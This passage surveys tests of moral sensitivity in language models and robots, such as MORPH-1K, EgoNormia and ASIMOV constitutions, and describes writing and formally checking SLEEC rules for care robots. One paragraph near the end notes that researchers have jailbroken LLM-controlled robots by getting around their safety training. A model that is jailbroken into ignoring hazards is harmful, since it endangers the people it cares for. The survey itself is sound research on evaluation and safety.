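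When a machine is given a written story, the writer may already have done the hardest part, which is picking out what matters morally. In a story about a home help who steals from a confused old man, the writer has left out everything irrelevant, and the words "steals" and "confused" show the reader what matters. A robot in the man's flat would perceive a radio playing, a half-eaten sandwich, a woman putting a banknote in her coat, and a man asking for the second time what day it is. The woman may be stealing from him, or he may have asked her to buy milk.

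*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) argues that existing tests may be a poor guide to how models will perform in the real world, because those tests mainly check whether a model's judgements match people's.

### Finding the relevant features in a story

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested six LLMs on two kinds of short story about moral problems. For each story, the models and a group of lay people had to list the morally relevant features, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each one mattered, reach an overall judgement, and say what else they would want to know.

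The first experiment used 12 stories from published collections. 590 assessors read pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five questions. In the second experiment, 586 assessors did the same for 12 new stories, which the researchers had rewritten with GPT-4o to remove morally loaded words and mix the relevant features with irrelevant details. The researchers also added answers from professional philosophers.

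The researchers turned the assessors' choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from head-to-head results. Each LLM gets a score, β, and the lay people's answers have a β of zero. The chance that an assessor prefers the LLM's answer to the human one is 1/(1 + e^(−β)). On the new stories, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a β of −0.35 for finding relevant features, so assessors would prefer its list about 41 percent of the time. The table gives this chance wherever the difference from lay people was statistically significant.

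| Model | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

On the published stories, four models beat lay people at finding relevant features, and no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five questions. On the new stories, no model beat people at finding features, and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash were also worse at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. The weakness was therefore in working out what matters, as sceptics would expect.

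The effect is fairly small, though. Even the worst model's list would win about two comparisons in five. The researchers also compared each model's first attempt with the best human answer to each story, rather than a typical one. This makes the models' success on the published stories more impressive and their failure on the new ones less worrying.

Selecting human answers can't by itself explain the reversal, because the researchers did so in both experiments. But the scores only compare models with people, so better human answers to the second set of stories would make the models seem to have got worse even if they hadn't. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage on stories it had rewritten.

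The philosophers did no better than lay people on any question, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps training in moral philosophy doesn't help people notice what matters in everyday stories. But the assessors were members of the public, who may not have preferred the answers another philosopher would.

Developers have since replaced all six models, so the experiments are better evidence about how to test moral sensitivity than about what current models can do.

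### Emotional distractors

An irrelevant detail may also change what a model decides to do. Psychologists have reported that people are more helpful when they smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a loud lawnmower. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar effects in LLMs.

They collected 60 mild distractors, half of them short stories and half pictures. A third were pleasant (a picnic), a third neutral and a third unpleasant (a foul smell). They put a distractor before a moral question and measured how it changed the model's choice between following a common moral rule and breaking it. Their measure is *p(f)* / (*p(f)* + *p(b)*), where *p(f)* is the probability that the model picks the action that follows the rule and *p(b)* is the probability that it picks the one that breaks it.

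On easy questions, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered the measure by more than 30 percent on average for one model, Llama 3.2 3B. But this is a very small model, and every kind of story made it worse, including the pleasant ones. When Shaw and colleagues compared unpleasant stories with neutral ones, the largest average drop was about 10 percent. Much of the 30 percent drop therefore probably comes from adding any story at all.

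GPT-4.1, the most capable of the four models in the main tests, was less affected. Unpleasant stories made it less likely to follow the rules in clear cases, but had no significant effect on how it judged other people's behaviour. Pictures had much weaker effects than stories, shifting results by at most about 1.5 percent, though the researchers tried them on only two small models. This is mildly reassuring for robots, which will often see unpleasant things such as rubbish bins. But a care robot will also often hear people complain, and its software may pass their words to the model as text.

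Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and made some of them more sensitive to it. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the effect in clear cases but did not remove it. The reasoning of one model, Qwen3 4B, suggests that the effect may arise when a model predicts what a person would do instead of working out what is right. In a case about a messy roommate, its reasoning covered whether the user might be in a bad mood and what such a person would be likely to do.

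People are sensitive to such distractors too, so these results don't show that machines are worse than people. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same questions and distractors.

### How stable newer models are

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) are much more optimistic about newer models. Four of the five authors also worked on the 2025 experiments. Their new benchmark, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 short cases about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in four areas of life, from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders.

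The researchers wanted a test that didn't require a judge. Human judges are slow and expensive, and many people who take online surveys now get their answers from AI. Using an LLM as the judge would require already knowing that it has the moral sensitivity the test is meant to measure. So they tested only whether a model finds the same features in a case after they add something irrelevant to it.

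Eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each case in a clean version and five noisy ones. Three of the noisy versions began with a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant story that Shaw and colleagues had used. The fourth had irrelevant details in the case itself, and the fifth came after an unrelated chat.

To compare two lists, a program turns every feature into a string of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning. It then scores pairs of features by cosine similarity, which measures how closely their strings point in the same direction and is 1 for a perfect match. For each feature on the clean list, the program finds the closest match on the noisy list, and it averages the scores of these matches over the whole clean list. It then does the same starting from the noisy list.

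The average similarity ranged from 0.80 for Nemotron 3 Super to 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. To set a floor for each model, Kilov and colleagues compared its lists for unrelated cases, which should have little in common. The floors ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. Every model scored at least about 0.16 above its floor under all five kinds of noise. A much weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored at or below the average floor under several kinds of noise, which shows that the measure can detect failure.

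Noise often changed how many features the models listed. The researchers think it affected how finely the models divided the same moral content, but they can't rule out that some of the moral content also changed in ways their measure is too coarse to detect.

This possibility is serious because the measure is an average. In an invented example, a model lists eight features of a clean case, one of which is that the patient is confused. In the noisy version, it finds seven of them again, each with a similarity of 0.9, but misses the confusion, whose closest match scores 0.6. The average is (7 × 0.9 + 0.6) / 8 ≈ 0.86, which equals the best models' score. A robot that made this mistake would treat a confused patient's refusal as an informed decision.

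Each list also combined three attempts, so a feature counted even if the model found it only once, whereas a robot that must act quickly has to rely on its first attempt.

A stable answer can also be wrong every time. A model that never detects confusion will leave it off both lists without lowering its score. Kilov and colleagues accept that stability is necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity, and they mention a model that gives generic answers to everything. The floors partly protect against this, since a model that gave the same list for every case would have a floor as high as its score. But they don't catch a model that gives each case its own plausible list and always leaves out the same kind of feature.

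The researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people, which used other cases and older models, to show that models find the right features in clean cases. In 2025 they had removed morally loaded words, but for MORPH-1K they scored the cases with a dictionary of moral vocabulary and preferred those with high scores. This is a sensible way to get clear examples of each kind of moral concern, but it also makes the new cases easier in one respect, because their wording often points to what matters, as "steals" does in the story about the home help.

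MORPH-1K shows that newer models are hard to distract from moral features that are already fairly clear in the text. This counts against the expectation that irrelevant details would overwhelm them, but it doesn't refute the 2025 result.

Kilov and colleagues tested how models reason about written cases in English when set to reason at length. They expect this ability to help with practical moral competence, partly because developers could build on it in further training, but they say one cannot infer practical competence from it.

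### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing the moral competence of LLMs. In the roadmap, a model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, but it is competent only if it bases those answers on morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026, a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches).

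This is a stricter standard than functional moral competence, but the basis of an answer also affects how reliable it is. A model that recommends respecting a patient's wishes whenever the word "refuses" appears will do well on most stories about refusals, but it will fail when a patient says nothing and closes her mouth.

The roadmap describes three problems in testing competence. One is that it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) calls this the facsimile problem. The training data probably includes the best-known moral puzzles and everything philosophers have written about them. Haas and colleagues therefore want tests with new questions, some designed to catch models that are guessing which answer people want.

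A second problem is that moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, and some details that seem important are irrelevant. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A model's answer can also change because of things that have nothing to do with the case. In an example UAB Reporter quotes from the roadmap, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

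The third problem is pluralism. According to UAB Reporter, it arises because moral standards vary between cultures and areas of life, so researchers may need separate tests for different cultures. Freire and colleagues instead describe it as a single model's ability to answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without having a stable one of its own. Both would cause trouble for a care robot, which could apply American manners in Algiers or treat the same refusal differently in the morning and at night.

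The roadmap suggests that a good test should vary each case in both relevant and irrelevant ways. MORPH-1K covers only the irrelevant changes. In the case of the old woman who refuses her evening tablet, the model's answer should stay the same if researchers change the day of the week or the colour of her cup, but it should change if they add that she took a tablet an hour ago. A model that ignored every change would handle only the irrelevant ones correctly.

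May doesn't think current AI systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. He also thinks existing tests can't establish competence, so he seems to mean mostly that nobody has shown current systems to be competent.

### Robot constitutions

A robot has to find the relevant features with its camera and microphone before it can reason about them. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested part of this ability in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. Their ASIMOV benchmark covers what they call semantic safety, the common-sense limits on behaviour that nobody could list in full. For example, a robot shouldn't put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

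The researchers generated images of dangerous scenes because staging real ones would be unsafe. They started with an ordinary picture from a robot's camera or a camera worn by a person. A model then suggested a risky addition, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator added it to the picture. Finally, the model wrote contexts for the scene and instructions that would lead to good, neutral or bad results. The researchers based other questions on hospital reports of injuries.

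Context can change the right answer. Picking up a chainsaw to cut off a table leg may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table. So the benchmark tests some of the sensitivity to context that sceptics think machines lack. The whole collection has almost three million instructions, but only 1,140 items have human labels.

Sermanet and colleagues also used these scenes to write robot constitutions, which are sets of rules in ordinary language that the model reads before it judges an action. In one example, a robot chef receives an instruction to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini 1.5 Pro identifies the fire hazard, cites the rule about hazards, and suggests turning off the stove first.

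In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws were in English. An LLM can now take a rule in English as input, which is progress towards executable norms, but a robot still has to notice a hazard before it can follow a rule about it.

The researchers generated the rules from the same kinds of scenes as the questions. For each bad outcome, a model wrote a rule to prevent it, and the researchers combined these rules into constitutions of different lengths. An automatic process then amended the rules to add nuance, which raised one constitution's agreement with people from 68.7 to 80.6 percent. The best generated constitution reached 84.3 percent, higher than with human-written rules or no rules. But because the questions and the rules came from the same process, the generated rules may suit this benchmark better than a real kitchen.

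Long constitutions were more robust when the underlying model was hostile or compromised, while very short ones relied more on the model behaving well. Sermanet and colleagues do not recommend one constitution for every robot, because laws and customs differ between places. They like the format because people can read and change the rules. Their position is close to the case for task-specific competence, even though the models are general.

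The model agreed with the human labels on 84.3 percent of the questions, so it differed on almost one in six. Some of these disagreements may not be mistakes, since the questions are about what is desirable, and people differ about that too. A bigger limitation is that the instruction often contains the answer. In one question, a young child is watching a recycling robot, and the robot is instructed to ignore the child and crush the rubbish. The words "ignore the child" draw attention to the child. A working robot would just have the job of crushing rubbish, and would have to notice the child without help.

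The researchers knew that models could often classify an instruction without considering much else, so they collected by hand a small set of everyday scenes in which the picture matters more. They also report that a robot could reject actions that broke its constitution. Rejecting a bad instruction is useful, but it is easier than noticing that an ordinary instruction has become dangerous.

Google DeepMind has used the benchmark on models built for robots. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), its technical report, defines the score as the share of yes-or-no answers that match people's assessments of safety. According to the report, the Gemini Robotics-ER models had extra training on questions of this kind, so good scores may partly reflect that training.

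*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, an upgraded benchmark that covers more kinds of real injury, uses generated video as well as pictures, and includes tasks about physical constraints. Video is closer to what a robot receives, but a person still chooses the clip and asks the question. Most of the examples concern injury or damage, so a robot could do very well on them and still keep feeding a patient who has decided to stop eating.

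### Norms in first-person video

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of norms, including privacy, politeness, cooperation and personal space. It used 1,077 video clips from wearable cameras, which show roughly what a robot in the wearer's position would see, and 1,853 questions about what the wearer should do next.

For each clip, a model chooses the best of five actions and then the best justification for it. It also selects every action that would be sensible. In one clip, the camera wearer's hiking partner is stuck in mud. Keeping a safe distance conflicts with helping, and the best answer is to get to dry ground first.

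People got both the action and the justification right 92.4 percent of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7 percent, and most models scored below 40 percent. Always choosing the same option would have scored 25.3 percent.

The test's design explains some of this gap. The researchers used AI to remove questions that a model could answer without the video. Two human checkers also had to agree on each answer, with the researchers settling disagreements, so it isn't surprising that other people usually agreed too. The researchers also chose cases where norms conflict, which are harder than most everyday situations. A score of 54 percent therefore doesn't mean that a robot would behave badly half the time. Developers have since released newer models, which may do much better.

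The test does show how much a written description can leave out. In one version, the models received a detailed description written by Gemini 1.5 Flash instead of the video. GPT-4o scored 21.0 percent with the description and 39.8 percent with the video, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 30.7 and 45.3 percent. Rezaei and colleagues think that written descriptions miss distances, movements and visible emotions. If they are right, a robot that converts its camera images into text for an LLM may lose the relevant feature before the text reaches the LLM.

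To find out why models fail, the researchers examined the reasoning that models gave on 100 of the tasks. They attributed more than 70 percent of the errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25 percent to perception. This counts against the idea that robots mainly need better perception, which the example of the vacuum cleaner and the cat might suggest. Models that did better overall made a larger share of their errors by ranking norms wrongly. This fits the view that weighing considerations will stay hard after other problems are solved.

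Perception and judgement are hard to separate, however. Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook the events in one video for a leg-press exercise and chose to help with the lift. It may have seen every object and still misunderstood what the people were doing, so a better camera probably wouldn't have helped.

The models did fairly well on safety and on anticipating other people's actions. They did badly on communication, which includes making one's intentions clear through gestures, speech or movement. A care robot constantly needs to do this. If it reaches across a patient's bed without warning, it may frighten her even without touching her.

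Rezaei and colleagues also improved a model's scores by letting it look up relevant examples from their collection. Its performance rose by 10 percent on EgoNormia questions it had not seen and nearly doubled on a separate set of robotics videos. This could help robots built for a single job. A hospital could collect examples from its own wards for its robot to consult, though the robot would still need to find examples that match the situation in front of it.

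### Between text and action

In all these tests, a researcher gives a model a case and asks about it. A care robot instead gets hours of video in which almost nothing matters morally, and nobody tells it when something does. The man who asks twice what day it is may do so two hours apart. A model that would list his confusion when asked about the case may never flag it unprompted, and these scores don't measure how often that would happen.

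The robot also has to think of its own options, whereas an EgoNormia question offers five actions and an ASIMOV question usually supplies the instruction to be judged. Many good responses in a home are hard to list beforehand, such as turning down the radio so that the old man can hear the question. A model could therefore be excellent at choosing from a list but poor at thinking of good actions itself.

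A robot may also have too little time to reason at length. The models in MORPH-1K did so, and in Shaw and colleagues' tests, reasoning made models less sensitive to distractors. Rezaei and colleagues found that reasoning models gained the most from a written description of the scene, but they point out that long reasoning often takes too much time for a robot. If a tea towel catches fire, the robot needs an answer in a second or two. So the settings that produce the most reassuring scores may be ones that a robot can't use in an emergency. Researchers could check this fairly easily by running the same tests with a time limit.

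Even if the model detects the relevant feature, the rest of the robot has to act on it. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes several layers of safety, including reasoning about the scene, respectful conversation and a low-level system that avoids collisions. A collision system can stop an arm before it hits a patient, but it cannot represent that she has changed her mind about being lifted. The model has to pass that information to the arm through whatever commands the designers provided. Runtime enforcement, in which software monitors a robot as it works and corrects it, can catch some failures, but only if the software can detect the relevant feature itself.

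People may also interfere with the robot's behavior. Sermanet and colleagues note that researchers have already jailbroken commercial robots controlled by LLMs, using inputs designed to get around the model's safety training. A robot that notices a hazard when its user is honest may fail to act on it when someone deceives it.

A more direct test would put a robot in a mock flat for a week with actors as residents. On most days nothing important would happen. On others, the actors would stage a refusal, a theft or a spell of confusion, along with innocent events that look very similar. The researchers would record what the robot noticed, how it responded and how often it reacted when nothing was wrong. Experienced carers could watch video of the same events and say when they would have stepped in, which would give a fair human comparison.

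None of these teams has run such a test. Until someone does, designers of care robots can't assume that a general model will notice a refusal on its own, so it is safer to specify in advance what should count as one.

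## Writing norms as rules a robot can follow

To specify in advance how a robot should respond to a refusal, a team has to write down which signals count as one, what the robot should do when it detects them, and when it should do something else. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for writing such rules, called SLEEC rules because they draw on social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms.

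Townsend and colleagues illustrate the five labels with dignity in adult care. A social rule might have the robot address a retired professor as "Professor", and a legal one might have it keep her personal information confidential unless she agrees to share it. An ethical rule would let her make her own tea if she has said she wants to. An empathetic rule would have the robot leave doors open so she can move around easily, and a cultural one would have it help her put on religious vestments. The labels overlap, and Townsend and colleagues don't try to draw sharp boundaries between them. A robot can carry out these instructions, unlike "respect her dignity", but they may not capture everything that matters about dignity.

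### From principles to rules

Their main example is a robot that helps a woman get dressed at home. It can understand speech, talk, see her through cameras, call a support team, and open or close the curtains. A group of stakeholders, such as users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers, first chooses the principles relevant to this job, including autonomy, privacy and the avoidance of harm. The group then finds a proxy for each principle and links it to something the robot can do. Following spoken instructions is a proxy for autonomy, and the robot has voice recognition, so the group can write a first rule: when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them.

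Next, the group looks for ways this rule could go wrong. The user may be undressed, so the group adds an exception: unless she is undressed, in which case the robot keeps the curtains closed and tells her why. But she may be very upset if the robot refuses, so the group adds another: unless she is highly distressed, in which case the robot opens the curtains. A further exception could cover nights when the lights are off and nobody can see in. The group stops when another round would not make it more confident in the rule.

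Each exception settles a conflict between principles. Townsend and colleagues deliberately leave their principles unranked, so the stakeholders have to judge which one matters most in the situation, and they may not agree. The method requires them to state their decision in a sentence that other people can read and dispute.

This decision is easy to dispute. A human carer would probably hand the woman a dressing gown and then open the curtains. The robot won't do that, because the rule includes only the responses its writers thought of.

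### The ALMI robot

Several of the same researchers have since built this method into a longer process. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, divide the work into five stages:

1. List what the robot can detect and do.
2. Write the rules with stakeholders, using proxies.
3. Check the rules for faults with formal tools.
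4. Build the rules into the robot.
5. Verify that the robot's design obeys the rules, before anyone deploys it.

A problem at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If the team can't solve the problem at all, it doesn't deploy the robot.

Their example is a prototype from the ALMI project, which put AI software on a wheeled robot with an arm. The robot is for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments who live at home. The project chose its two jobs together with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. The robot helps the user cook a simple pasta dish, and it calls for help if the user is lying on the floor or there is a fire.

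The list of capabilities contains events and measures. Events happen at an instant and have capitalized names, such as MealTime or HumanOnFloor. Measures are facts the robot can look up when it needs them, and their names start with a lowercase letter, as in userOccupied. Some entries are on the list only because of norms. For example, a robot could call an ambulance without being able to check whether the user agrees, but the team added a measure called humanAssents after considering the principles that apply to care robots.

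A rule has the form "when *event* and *condition* then *response* within *time*, unless *exception* then *other response*". The condition, time limit and exceptions are optional. For example, one of ALMI's rules is "when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes". The table breaks this rule and two others from Calinescu and colleagues into their parts.

| Rule | When | Then | Unless | In that case |
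|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser, in at most 10 minutes | userOccupied | RemindLater |
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport, in at most 2 minutes | no exception | – |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport, in at most 4 minutes | humanAssents is false | no CallEmergencySupport for 4 minutes |

R1 lets the robot postpone a reminder if the user is busy. R2 deals with fires. R3 has the robot call for help after a fall, but forbids the call for four minutes if the user doesn't agree.

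Almost anyone can read these rules, which is an advantage over a trained network. A carer who knows no programming might notice that R1 has the robot put off the reminder but doesn't make it give the reminder later, which would matter to a user who forgets meals. Another rule may deal with this, since the three are only a sample.

### How to read "unless"

Rules that look like ordinary English can mislead people because ordinary English is often ambiguous. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) examine the word "unless". If someone says that Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome, most listeners will assume she stays away when she is there. But the speaker can add, without contradiction, that she may join remotely from Rome. So the original sentence only covers the case where she isn't in Rome.

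They therefore define "P unless Q" as ¬Q → P, or "if not Q, then P". SLEEC rules often add what should happen if the exception is true, so "P unless Q, in which case R" becomes:

- (¬Q → P) ∧ (Q → R)

If an exception doesn't specify what the robot should do instead, it only cancels the rule. For example, a rule may require a robot to start dressing the user within ten minutes of her request "unless curtainsOpen". Its writers probably meant that the robot mustn't dress her while the curtains are open. But the exception only removes the requirement to start within ten minutes, so the robot may still dress her in view of the street.

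The curtain rule and its two exceptions can be written as three lines of logic. Let *a* mean that the user asks to have the curtains opened, *d* that she is dressed, and *h* that she is highly distressed. Let *o* mean that the robot must open the curtains, *n* that it must not open them, and *s* that it must say why.

- a ∧ d → o
- a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s
- a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o

Engineers can give these lines to standard software, such as a SAT solver (which looks for a way to make a set of logical statements all true) or the programming language Prolog. If the robot reports that the user has asked, is undressed and isn't distressed, the software derives *n* and *s*, so the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains. Troquard and colleagues ran the rule in two such systems and got the answers they expected.

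They also prove that working out what a set of SLEEC rules requires is coNP-complete, which means roughly that nobody knows a method fast enough for every set. Like Stenseke's results about planning, this result describes the worst case. Rule sets for real robots have so far been small enough that the difficulty is unlikely to matter much.

Researchers read a series of exceptions differently. According to Calinescu and colleagues, the robot follows the last exception that is true. Troquard and colleagues treat each exception as an exception to the one before it, so it counts only if all the earlier ones are also true. They mention that the clauses could be grouped differently.

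Both readings give the same answers for the curtain rule, but they would differ if the last clause told the robot to phone the support team, instead of opening the curtains, when the user is highly distressed. Suppose a woman who is dressed but highly distressed asks for the curtains to be opened. If the last true exception takes precedence, the robot phones the support team. On the nested reading, the clause about distress applies only to people who are undressed, so the robot opens the curtains instead. The stakeholders could have wanted either result, so someone has to explain the difference to them before they sign off on the rule.

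The translation into simple logic also has two gaps. It treats "must open" and "must not open" as unrelated symbols, so the software won't detect a clash between them unless an engineer adds a rule that they can't both be true. It also can't represent time limits such as "within 4 minutes", which ALMI's rules need.

### A refusal and a smoke alarm

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines the time limits exactly. If an event at time *t* triggers the response "call within 2 minutes", the robot must call at some point from *t* to *t* + 2. If it triggers "not call within 4 minutes", the robot must not call from *t* to *t* + 4. Two rules conflict when the period in which the robot must act lies entirely inside a period in which it must not.

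This can happen with R2 and R3. Suppose a man is lying on the floor and doesn't agree to a call, and then the smoke alarm goes off. The minutes in the table start when the robot detects him and triggers R3.

| Alarm goes off at | R2 requires a call between | Permitted times with a 4-minute bar | Permitted times with a 1-minute bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 2 | none | after 1, up to 2 |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | none | after 1, up to 3 |
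| 2 | 2 and 4 | none | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | after 4, up to 5 | 3 to 5 |

If the alarm goes off in the first two minutes, the robot will break one of the rules whatever it does. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the bar to one minute, which removes the conflict. (Their prose gives the original bar as three minutes, but the printed rule has four, and the table above follows the printed rule.)

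The shorter bar lets the robot obey both rules, but if the alarm goes off straight away, the robot must still wait a full minute before calling, even with a man on the floor and smoke in the flat. No sensible carer would wait, because the man refused help with a fall, not with a fire.

The repair also depends on the order of events. Suppose the alarm goes off first and the robot, which has two minutes to call, lets one minute pass. If the man then falls and refuses help, the new bar covers the rest of the two minutes, and the conflict returns. A robot that calls as soon as it detects smoke avoids this, but R2 doesn't require it to call that quickly.

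Adding an exception for smoke to R3 wouldn't solve the problem either. In Feng and colleagues' semantics, the robot tests the exceptions when the rule is triggered, and there may be no smoke yet when the man falls. The team seems to need a ranking in which the fire rule overrides the refusal rule. Calinescu and colleagues do give the smoke alarm higher priority when they describe how to build the rules into the robot. But that ranking isn't in the rules they print, so a carer who read only the rules wouldn't know about it.

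### The person who cannot answer

R3 has a second, more serious fault. The measure humanAssents is false both when the user says no and when he is unconscious and says nothing. So R3 stops the robot from calling for help when he needs it most.

As printed, R3 bars the robot from calling emergency services for an unresponsive person only during the first four minutes, although Calinescu and colleagues say the robot can never call. The rule doesn't require a call after those four minutes, so a robot could follow R3 and still leave an unconscious person on the floor all night.

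The repaired rule, R3′, adds a measure, userResponsive, so that the bar on calling applies only to someone who is able to respond. It also shortens the bar to one minute. If the person is responsive and doesn't assent, the robot must wait that long before calling, but it must still call within four minutes of detecting someone on the floor.

The new measure requires a new ability: the robot could ask "Are you okay?" and use its perception software to check for a response. The robot the team planned couldn't do this, so they have to return to the first stage. Writing a norm down exactly can reveal that a machine lacks something it needs.

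R3′ is still incomplete, because it doesn't specify what the robot must do after the first minute. If the man is awake and says no, the robot must not call for a minute, but after that it may either call or not call. It could obey the rule and still phone an ambulance after 61 seconds, against his clear wishes, or go back to fetching pasta and never check on him again. If he loses consciousness after three minutes, R3′ requires a call only if the robot detects him on the floor anew, which triggers the rule again.

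A better rule would probably have the robot ask again every few minutes, and call if he stops answering. More generally, Calinescu and colleagues note that consent can last for days or weeks, while a robot processes sensor data many times a second, so somebody has to decide how often it should check each measure.

### Checking pairs of rules and whole sets

A careful reader can find faults like these in a set of three rules. But ALMI had 39 rules when Feng and colleagues studied it, which makes 741 pairs to compare, so teams use software. Feng and colleagues define the main faults, and the table gives examples based on theirs.

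| Fault | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The robot can't obey all the rules, either whenever a certain rule applies or only in some situations | One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and another forbids it for 40 minutes |
| Redundancy | Removing a rule would make no difference to what the robot may do | A rule to open the curtains within 30 minutes adds nothing if other rules already make the robot do it within 20 |
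| Over-restrictiveness | The rules prevent something the robot should be able to do | The robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of the call, so it can't stay with the patient for 30 minutes |
| Insufficiency | The robot can obey every rule and still do something people want to prevent | The robot may dress the user with the curtains open, because the rule only cancels its duty to start within 10 minutes |

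SLEEC-TK, one of the two main tools, translates the rules into tock-CSP, a formal language for sequences of events in which each "tock" marks one unit of time. A program called FDR then searches for pairs of rules that conflict or make each other redundant. Calinescu and colleagues use this method to detect the clash between the refusal and the smoke alarm.

When FDR finds a conflict, it produces a sequence of events and tocks that leads to it. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, note that people without technical training find these sequences hard to interpret. This is a drawback because the lawyers and carers who wrote the rules are the ones who should decide how to repair them. The paper's tool uses a large language model to help people understand and fix the conflict.

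Checking rules in pairs can miss a conflict among three. Suppose the team in the third example turns its wish into a rule that the robot must not leave for 30 minutes after a fall. The robot can obey any two of the three rules by calling support and leaving, calling support and staying, or staying without calling anyone. But it can't obey all three after a fall, because it has to call within 10 minutes and leave at most 15 minutes after the call, so it must leave within 25 minutes.

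The other tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, checks the whole set of rules together. It translates them into a richer logic that can handle time and uses a solver to check whether any course of events satisfies given conditions. To test for insufficiency, the team writes down something it wants to prevent, called a concern. If the solver finds a course of events in which the robot obeys every rule and the concern still comes true, the rules are insufficient. To test for over-restrictiveness, the team writes down something the robot should be able to do. If the solver shows that the robot can never do it without breaking a rule, the rules are too strict.

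Feng and colleagues tried this tool on nine case studies, including ALMI, a dressing robot, a hospital triage system and a drone-like agent that protects forests. Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, worked in small teams and wrote 233 rules, in sets of 15 to 39. The dressing robot's 31 rules had 39 exceptions in total.

The tool identified 62 faults. The teams had already met to review their rules by hand and agree on them, so this is good evidence that thoughtful people miss many faults when they read rules. The exact number is less certain, because *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes what seems to be the same exercise, also with 233 rules, but reports 40 faults. Even the lower count means at least one fault for every six rules.

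The people who wrote the rules did not develop the tool, but they did co-author the study, so outsiders might write worse rules or find the tool harder to use. Feng and colleagues did not compare their tool numerically with earlier ones because, they say, the tools are designed to find different faults.

Kolyakov and colleagues later improved the tool's explanations and tested them on a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer. The old version listed the value of every measure at each moment of a conflict, though people needed only a few. In one ALMI conflict, it showed 15 values, while the new version showed only the 3 that were useful. All four people resolved faults faster with the new version. The psychologist's time per conflict fell by more than half, while the doctor, who was already quick, improved by about a quarter.

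The test had only four participants, and each used the two versions on different case studies, so some of the difference may come from the cases. The researchers also attribute part of the improvement to autocomplete. More importantly, the test measured how quickly people resolved a fault, not whether the new rule was morally better. Shortening ALMI's bar to one minute would count as resolving the conflict, even though the robot would then wait while the flat filled with smoke.

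Teams can also use the checks to start a discussion. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, record human values as goals alongside the system's ordinary goals, turn them into SLEEC rules, and use the conflicts the software detects as topics for negotiation during design. They showed that this is feasible for a network of medical sensors worn on the body. This seems the right way to use the tools, since software can detect a conflict between two rules, but people have to decide which rule should take priority.

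### Building the rules in and verifying the design

Calinescu and colleagues propose that, after checking the rules, the team build them into the robot in two ways. First, the training data includes situations labelled as obeying or breaking the rules, such as a fall with the user's assent and one without it. Second, the rules serve as guardrails that constrain the robot's actions while it works.

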